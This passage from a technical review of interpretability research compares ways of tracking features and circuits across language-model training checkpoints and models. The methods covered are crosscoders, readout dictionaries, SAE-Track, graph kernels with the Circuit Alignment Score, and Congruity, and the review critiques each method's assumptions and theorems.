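The decoder norm might be misleading, because a feature's activation depends on all 32 checkpoints. The encoder could detect a plural subject mainly from the final model's activations. An early checkpoint's decoder vector might then be long just because plural subjects often end in "-s", which even an untrained model's activations reflect. To check, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from a single checkpoint's activations whether each feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so a larger norm usually means that the checkpoint represents the feature better.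 However, the test used a crosscoder with 6,144 features, much smaller than the main one with 98,304.

Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders are unlikely to split a shared feature in two, because doing so wastes space in the dictionary. They did find rare cases of it among very active features. Their sparsity penalty differs from the original one, but it still sums a separate term for each checkpoint, so one feature that lasts throughout training adds the same penalty as two that each cover half of it. Only the limited number of features discourages splitting, and this limit has less effect as the dictionary grows.

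Some of the measured continuity may come from the method, because all 32 decoders started from identical weights and so every feature began with the same direction at every checkpoint. Training could overcome this, since most features' directions before step 1,000 ended up nearly perpendicular to their later ones. After step 1,000, directions rotated more gradually. Starting each decoder from different random weights would test whether they still do so without the shared starting point.

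### A dictionary of weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, also fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints, but they used weights instead of activations. The weights came from the readout, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so rows correspond across checkpoints without matching, and the method needs no text. Each token's feature strengths are the same at every checkpoint, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint.

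The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the readouts of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia-160m, they reconstructed held-out checkpoints nearly as well as the ones they were fitted to. This is better evidence of real continuity than a good fit to the training checkpoints, although a held-out checkpoint probably resembles its neighbours.

As with activations, the method builds in some of the continuity between checkpoints. A feature can strengthen, fade or change direction, and weakly associated tokens can drop out of it, but the relative strengths of the remaining tokens can't change. The sparsity penalty, however, slightly favors two features that each cover part of training over one that lasts throughout, because it penalizes each use more heavily for features that are active more often over the whole of training.

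He et al. found that the Pythia readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens). This affects some of the role scores for attention heads. The copy score for name movers is computed by passing a head's output through the readout, so it can rise when the readout changes even if the head does not. Tigges et al. saw name movers emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens, which partly overlaps with this period. Recalculating the early scores with the final readout would help separate the two causes, provided the residual stream's coordinates have not changed too much.

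### Starting from the previous checkpoint's weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. It trains one SAE per checkpoint, starting each from the weights of the one before. A feature keeps the same index throughout, so one can follow feature 500 across checkpoints without having to match features. The later SAEs also need much less training. For Pythia-410m, the first SAE used 300 million tokens and each later one used 5 or 15 million.

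Unlike a crosscoder, SAE-Track lets a feature's firing pattern change. Xu and colleagues (not the Xu who studied attention patterns) found that features for single tokens existed from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Some features switched from one token or concept to another. A position in the feature list therefore may not hold the same feature at every checkpoint, and Xu and colleagues call strict tracking across checkpoints impractical. Feature directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled, as in Stecher and colleagues' study.

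Some of the continuity probably comes from the inherited weights. The features an SAE learns depend partly on its starting weights. Each SAE in the chain starts from its predecessor's solution and gets little further training, so it will tend to stay close to that solution even if many other solutions would fit equally well.

As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and saw the same overall pattern of feature formation, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the order of training. But the backward chain also inherits weights, so the control can't measure how much of the continuity comes from that inheritance. A more direct test would be to start two chains from different SAE seeds and compare their features at the final checkpoint. If the features differed as much as those of unrelated SAEs, each chain's continuity would partly reflect its starting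 point.

### Shared features and different connections

Each crosscoder in these studies covers only one layer of each model, so a shared feature is at most a shared node in a circuit. For example, both checkpoints might represent a plural subject in layer 6. An attention head could write that feature at the first checkpoint and an MLP block at the second, and different later heads could read it at each. The feature could have the same decoder norm and indirect effect at both checkpoints even if all its connections had changed.

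Ge and colleagues came closest to studying circuits. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", they ranked layer-6 features in Pythia-160m by their effect on the verb. A few dozen features were enough to restore most of the model's performance, or to disrupt it when removed. The largest contributor changed during training among three features that track the phrase between subject and verb. They describe this as circuit-level evolution, but they measured only each feature's effect on the output, not how features affect one another. Bayazit and colleagues leave the extension to circuits for future work.

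One could compare connections between features by training crosscoders on two layers, then measuring in each checkpoint how much removing a lower-layer feature changes each upper-layer feature. The features already correspond across checkpoints, so one could compare the resulting edges directly using the Jaccard index or containment.

The shared encoder complicates this measurement. Because it adds up input from all checkpoints, it might detect the upper feature mainly from the later checkpoint's activations. Removing an earlier feature at the first checkpoint would then hardly change the upper feature's measured activation, and a real connection would look absent. Measuring the change in the first checkpoint's own activations along the upper feature's decoder direction would be safer. This would still miss connections that pass through the reconstruction error, which in the Pythia triplet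 was largest at the final checkpoint.

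## Comparing whole circuits without pairing their parts

All the methods so far need some way to match the parts of two circuits, by label, role, similarity or shared features. Two recent methods are meant to work without matching parts. Graph kernels compare the shapes of two circuits. Congruity compares the activations of two models with those of altered versions of each, without using the wiring.

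### Three graph kernels on a small example

A graph kernel is a function that takes two graphs and returns a similarity score, usually by comparing small patterns within them. Two circuits with four nodes and three edges each can still differ in shape. In the first, a chain, the signal passes from A to B to C to D. In the second, a fork, it passes from A to B and then from B to both C and D. The letters are only for reference, and the kernels below ignore them.

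A treelet kernel counts small trees, which are connected patterns without loops.

| Pattern | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Single node | 4 | 4 |
| One edge | 3 | 3 |
| Two edges in a row | 2 | 2 |
| One node feeding two others | 0 | 1 |
| Three edges in a row | 1 | 0 |
| The whole fork | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the two counts in each row and adding up the products gives 29. The same calculation gives 30 for the chain with itself and 31 for the fork with itself. The usual normalisation is

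$$\kappa(G,G')=\frac{K(G,G')}{\sqrt{K(G,G)\,K(G',G')}},$$

so the similarity is $29/\sqrt{30\times 31}$, or 0.95. This is high for such different wiring because single nodes and edges dominate the count. With only the patterns of three or more nodes, the score falls to 0.73. Larger patterns are no guarantee against this problem, however. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared graphs of legal decision rules, and a kernel that counts patterns of three to five nodes scored above 0.95 throughout and could not separate the experimental conditions.

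A random-walk kernel counts pairs of walks, one in each graph, that have the same length. For lengths of zero, one, two and three edges, the chain has 4, 3, 2 and 1 walks and the fork has 4, 3, 2 and 0, which gives a normalised score of 0.98. A walk follows only one branch at a time, so the score reflects the loss of the longest walk but not the branching. The kernel is also slow. In the complexity model of *Attributed-graphs kernel implementation using local detuning of neutral-atoms Rydberg Hamiltonian* (2025), its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of nodes, so doubling a circuit's nodes multiplies it by 64.

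An optimal-transport kernel gives each node an equal share of its circuit, then matches the shares of two circuits so that the matched nodes' descriptions differ as little as possible on average. If the description is the number of outgoing edges, the chain's nodes have 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the fork's have 1, 2, 0 and 0. In the best match, two of the four pairs differ by one edge each, so the distance is 0.5. Soft matching of attention heads uses the same calculation, so this kernel does pair parts, although nobody has to supply the pairs.

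Node labels determine what any of these kernels can detect. Without labels, a kernel compares only shape. If each node is labeled with its layer and head number, a treelet kernel behaves much like an overlap score and becomes meaningless when comparing models trained from different seeds. Labels such as "attention head" and "MLP block" are a compromise that also works for models of different sizes.

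### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used graph kernels to compare circuits in image classifiers. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.) For each class of object, such as dogs, they extracted one circuit from each domain, such as photographs or cartoons. They then compared every class's circuit in one domain with every class's circuit in another. If $S_{ij}$ is the kernel similarity between class $i$ in the first domain and class $j$ in the second, the Circuit Alignment Score is

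$$\mathrm{CAS}=\underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;S_{ij}\;-\;\underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;S_{ij}.$$

The first term is the average similarity of circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. For example, if the dog circuits from photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, the horse circuits 0.7, and the two dog-horse pairs 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The score can range from −1 to 1.

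The subtraction corrects for uniformly high kernel scores. If all pairs of circuits score 0.95, the alignment score is 0. This serves much the same purpose as a cross-task baseline for the Jaccard index. But averages of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same alignment score as averages of 0.5 and 0.1. In the first case, each class's circuit stays similar across domains, but different classes also have similar circuits. In the second, the classes have distinct circuits, but these change a lot between domains. Reporting both averages would distinguish the two cases.

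The circuits are unusual because most of their nodes belong to adapters, small trainable networks that Banerjee and colleagues inserted at three points in a pretrained image model. The circuits therefore give only a partial picture of the pretrained model. Banerjee and colleagues trained only the adapters and the final classification layer. They then set each adapter neuron to zero in turn and kept the 30 per layer with the largest effects on the class in question. In vision transformers, they also included attention heads. They drew an edge between two units in successive adapter layers if disabling the first changed the second by more than a small threshold.

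### Predicting accuracy in a new domain

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to predict how well a classifier would do in a domain it had never seen. They trained 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. The main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three of these domains and scored it by the average alignment between pairs of training domains. They then tested whether classifiers with higher scores were more accurate in the fourth domain.

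The rank correlation between score and accuracy averaged 0.88 over the four choices of test domain. For comparison, the paper gives 0.58 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Bali and colleagues used to compare residual streams. CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

In linear CKA, $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of one network's activation vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the other network. The tilde means that every row and column has been shifted to have mean zero. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the inputs the same way, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

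The table also includes a simpler predictor, the classifier's accuracy on held-out images from its training domains.

| Dataset | Classes | Circuit alignment | Accuracy in training domains | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The advantage over ordinary accuracy is smaller than the advantage over CKA but still substantial on all three datasets. (For DomainNet, the paper's values for the six test domains average 0.76 rather than 0.79.) The CKA result is harder to interpret because the paper describes two calculations. CKA compared numerical summaries of the circuit graphs according to the main text, but activations in the layer before the output according to an appendix. Only the second would make the result a comparison between wiring and activations.

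Some of the 0.88 correlation comes from differences between training methods. Classifiers trained in the standard way cluster at low alignment and low accuracy, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work in every domain, cluster at high alignment and high accuracy. But the correlation was also 0.89 to 0.96 among classifiers that shared a training method, so differences between methods don't fully explain it.

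The study also measured rerun noise, which many circuit comparisons omit. When Banerjee and colleagues extracted circuits from separate subsets of one PACS domain, the average dissimilarity (one minus the kernel similarity) was 0.10, compared with 0.50 between domains. After they subtracted the noise, the remaining difference between domains was larger than the noise in 47 of the 48 classifiers. Subtracting it also raised the score's correlation with accuracy by 0.03, so the correlation does not arise merely because less accurate classifiers have noisier circuits.

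The score depends strongly on the search settings. The average alignment on PACS was 0.12 with 5 neurons per layer, 0.38 with 30, and 0.44 with 164. Narrower adapters also scored higher, at 0.48 for the narrowest and 0.31 for the widest, even though the classifiers with the narrowest adapters were less accurate in new domains. Banerjee and colleagues explain that narrow adapters lack the capacity to express differences between domains. The same effect could make a small language model look more stable than a large one.

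According to a theorem in the paper, the ranking of classifiers becomes reliable as the number of domains grows. If two classifiers' scores differ by $m$ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across domains, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from $M$ sampled domains is at most $\sigma^2/(Mm^2)$. For a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing this bound to 5% takes 80 domains, but PACS has only three training domains at a time. The theorem covers only the ranking by alignment score. Banerjee and colleagues assume that alignment and accuracy rank classifiers in the same order, and support this with the observed correlations.

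### From image domains to checkpoints

The 0.88 result is evidence about image classifiers in different domains, not about checkpoints of language models. Both circuits in each comparison came from the same network, so their parts had common labels and a Jaccard index could have been computed. The paper's baselines don't include one, so it is unclear whether the kernel contributed anything that a simple overlap score would have missed.

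Another experiment comes closer to comparing separate models. Banerjee and colleagues used an image generator to produce domains that shift gradually from paintings to photographs, and trained classifiers on each domain from the same starting weights. Alignment with the painting circuits fell steadily as the images became more photographic, for all four architectures and all three kernels. This is a useful check that the score responds to the size of a change, but it does not test models with unrelated labels because the classifiers shared their starting weights.

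In the paper's one result from during training, alignment and accuracy rose together in a strong classifier, and both levelled off at low values in a weak one. Each alignment score compares two domains at the same checkpoint, so the scores can show that a network's circuits are becoming more consistent across domains, but not that its later circuits resemble its earlier ones.

To compare checkpoints, one could replace the classes with tasks. The rows of the matrix would be the circuits for IOI, subject-verb agreement and other tasks at an early checkpoint, and the columns would be the same tasks' circuits at a later one. A high score would mean that each task's circuit resembles its later version much more than it resembles the circuits for other tasks. All circuits should have the same number of edges, since the score rises with circuit size. For models of different sizes, the nodes would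 need labels that exist in both, such as component type and relative depth.

Circuits with similar wiring can compute different things. In an IOI circuit, a name mover and a copy-suppression head could receive the same inputs and both write to the logits. Swapping one for the other would leave the graph's shape unchanged but reverse the effect on the name. Signed edge weights might reveal this swap, but not a head that had begun to copy a different kind of word with the same strength. Conversely, if three heads share the work that one head used to do, the graph changes shape although the algorithm may be the same. If two circuits share labels, a transfer test can check whether one still performs the other's function.

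### Comparing models with their own altered copies

Congruity, which comes from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), does not use graphs. The paper starts from the finding in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) that several circuits can carry out one algorithm and several algorithms can describe one circuit. Comparing a single circuit from each model could therefore give different answers depending on which circuits are chosen.

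Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of models. They call an algorithmic description of a circuit an interpretation, and every model that the description fits an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Nobody can list all the implementations, so Congruity draws a sample:

1. In each model, find components that have no effect on the task, such as heads outside the IOI circuit.
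2. Make several versions of each model by altering some of those components. All versions of a model should still follow the same algorithm.
3. Run two versions of model 1 and one version of model 2 on the same prompts, and record their activations.
4. Check whether the first version of model 1 is closer to the second version of model 1 than to the version of model 2. Repeat with other versions, and call the share of cases in which it is closer $p_1$.
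5. Exchange the models' roles to get $p_2$.

The congruity is then

$$1-|p_1+p_2-1|.$$

To measure the distance in step 4, one fits a linear map from the first set of activations to the second, and another in the reverse direction. The distance is the larger of the two remaining errors. The maps may not increase a vector's norm, but they can change its number of dimensions, for example from 768 to 2,560. One can therefore compare models of different widths without matching their heads.

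If the models are easy to tell apart, each version is always closer to its sibling, so both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0. If versions of the two models are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer half the time, so both shares are ½ and the congruity is 1.

But the congruity is also 1 if $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$, which can happen when the alterations are much stronger in one model. Suppose that model 1's versions are all identical and that the squared distance between the two unaltered models is 1. Each version of model 2 differs from the original by a squared distance of 2, in its own random direction. With many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distances add up. The squared distance between two versions of model 2 is then about 4, but each is only about 3 from model 1. Model 2's versions are therefore always closer to model 1's than to each other,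 so $p_2=0$, while $p_1=1$ because model 1's versions are identical. This gives a perfect score even though the models differ. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would expose such a case.

Even when alterations are equally strong, their strength can also change the result. Suppose again that the original models have a squared distance of 1. If each alteration adds 0.05, versions of one model are about 0.1 apart and versions of different models about 1.1 apart, so the congruity is 0. If each alteration adds 5, these distances are 10 and 11. When distances vary by 20% from pair to pair, a version of the same model is closer than a version of the other model in only about 63% of cases, and the congruity is roughly 0.7. The two models now look fairly similar only because their versions vary more. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the level at which Congruity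 compares interpretations. A study should therefore report the distances and show how altering more of the unused components changes the score.

### Six algorithms for one task

To test the method where the right answer is known, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways, and the other two look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and widths between 32 and 2,048. Every variant was at least 96% accurate.

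Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-checking algorithms. The 0.43 may include comparisons of each algorithm with itself. If those scored close to 1, the average for pairs of different sorting algorithms would be about 0.24. Either way, congruity was higher for related algorithms than for unrelated ones, and it distinguished between models that gave nearly the same answers.

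This is good evidence that activations can reveal differences between algorithms, but the calibration does not carry over directly to pretrained models. The 100 variants of each algorithm were separately trained networks, each trained to represent the algorithm's intermediate steps in a way that responds correctly to interventions. For GPT-2 and Pythia, all versions of a model share the same weights and differ only in some heads' outputs. These versions probably resemble each other much more closely than the variants do, which makes two models easier to tell apart. A score of 0.2 may therefore mean something different in the two experiments.

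### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They made ten versions of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside its circuit with outputs from a prompt with the two names swapped. They compared the versions on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other (it is unclear from the text which is which), and 0.13 between families.

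This pattern fits earlier work on the individual circuits. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use much the same IOI circuit, and Tigges and colleagues' role analysis found a consistent algorithm across Pythia sizes. The opposite effects of copy-suppression heads in Pythia and GPT-2 small also fit the pattern. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160m would be enough to understand how Pythia-2.8b solves the task. But Pythia-160m's circuit lacks the larger models' duplicate-token heads, so interpreting only the smaller model would miss part of the larger model's circuit.

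The difference between 0.13 and the within-family averages is also weak evidence about the models' algorithms, because the families differ in other ways. The Pythia models share their training text, its order, their tokenizer and their arrangement of attention and MLP blocks, and GPT-2 differs from them in all of these. These factors could make activations on IOI sentences similar among Pythia models and dissimilar between Pythia and GPT-2, regardless of how the models solve the task.

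Another of Sun and Toneva's results adds to this concern. They compared GPT-2's activations when it predicts the next token of ordinary text with its activations when it names a word's part of speech. The average congruity over all tokens was 0.48, far higher than the score for two model families doing the same task, so the score may depend more on the model than on the algorithm. The score was significantly higher than 0.48 for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets, as one would expect if predicting these tokens depends on grammar. The method therefore does seem to pick up some differences between tasks within one model.

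Two pairs do not fit the family pattern. Pythia-160m scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 medium, and so did Pythia-410m with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the models' name movers may be similar, but they consider the cause unclear. Unequal alterations could also explain these results, since they can produce a high score for models that differ. The separate values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ for these pairs would help decide between the two explanations.

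The method also needs a circuit first, or at least a reliable list of components that don't matter, which Sun and Toneva point out is easier to find than a minimal circuit. But if a search wrongly lists an important head as unused in one model, altering it will make that model's versions differ more from each other. The Pythia models in this comparison also have between 144 and 1,024 heads, so altering all unused heads is a very different intervention in the smallest and largest models.

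Three controls would make the IOI result easier to interpret:

- Alter a random set of heads instead of those outside the circuit. If the scores hardly change, the circuit contributes little to them.
- Compare GPT-2 and Pythia on a task that they solve in the same way. A low score would then reflect the model family.
- Compare Pythia models of one size that differ only in seed. If role analysis shows that two of them use different algorithms, their congruity should be low despite the shared data and tokenizer.

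### Do the two theories contradict each other?

Both papers support their methods with theorems that seem to conflict but start from different premises. Banerjee and colleagues prove that measures based on activations, such as CKA, cannot detect a change in the path that a computation takes through the network. Sun and Toneva state that the similarity of activations gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two interpretations to be equivalent. If the first result held for all activations, it would be hard to see how the second could be useful.

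| | Banerjee and colleagues | Sun and Toneva |
|---|---|---|
| Objects compared | Two particular families of circuits | All implementations of two interpretations |
| Activations considered | The layer before the output | Every layer in the representation |
| Meaning of "the same" | The same wiring | The same set of implementations |
| New path, same output | A different circuit | Equivalent if the interpretation still fits |

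Banerjee and colleagues' proof replaces a circuit with another that follows a different path but produces the same activations just before the output. A measure that uses only those activations must give both circuits the same value. That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't apply to measures that also use earlier layers, where the two paths may differ. It also doesn't rule out CKA in general, because researchers can calculate CKA at any layer. Sun and Toneva's six algorithms are a counterexample to the broader claim that activations can't distinguish circuits, because activations separated models with nearly identical answers.

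The paper's theory also treats rerouting inconsistently. The proof about activations counts a rerouted circuit as having drifted, so the graph kernel has to give it a low similarity. Another theorem states that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every domain has matching circuits for each class, apart from redundant rerouting. The paper concludes that these circuits score highly by assuming a kernel that respects functional equivalence, but a kernel cannot both penalise rerouting and ignore it. The case for the Circuit Alignment Score therefore rests mainly on its correlation with accuracy.

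Sun and Toneva's theorems prove less than "necessary and sufficient" suggests. Let $d$ be the distance between two models' activations, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between their interpretations' sets of implementations. One of the two main results is

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{d-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}+1}.$$

Here $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the models' outputs, and $\mathrm{Lip}$ measures how sensitive the activations are to changes in the circuit. Each $\delta$ bounds the error of a linear map that predicts a layer's activations from the model's output, or the output from the activations. The result is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations. But a lemma in the same paper proves that $d$ is never larger than $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$, so the right-hand side is never positive, and the inequality follows just from the fact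 that a distance can't be negative.

The other result works in the opposite direction:

$$\varepsilon\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of one interpretation, and $\omega$ is the error from estimating distances between circuits using activations. Even if two models have identical activations, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is at least $\kappa_1+\kappa_2$. An interpretation that allows many different implementations has a large $\kappa$, so similar activations guarantee very little.

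The theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different objects and use different standards of sameness. They leave open the case that matters most here, in which two models give the same outputs but use different algorithms. Banerjee and colleagues' proof considers only the last layer before the output. In Sun and Toneva's theory, similar outputs and small values of $\delta$ imply that the activations are similar, whatever the algorithm. Whether activations in real models reveal a difference in algorithm is an empirical question, and the six-algorithm experiment is the best evidence so far that they can.

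Whether a method detects rerouting also depends on the kind of rerouting. If two heads in the same layer swap roles completely, the residual stream after every layer and the unlabelled graph stay the same, so neither CKA on the residual stream nor a graph kernel without labels would detect a change. This is reasonable because the swap only relabels the model. In Pythia-160m, the main successor head changed from (5,9) to (11,0), six layers higher. CKA on the layers in between could detect such a move, while CKA on the final layer might not. An unlabelled graph kernel would detect it only if the new head had different connections from the old one.
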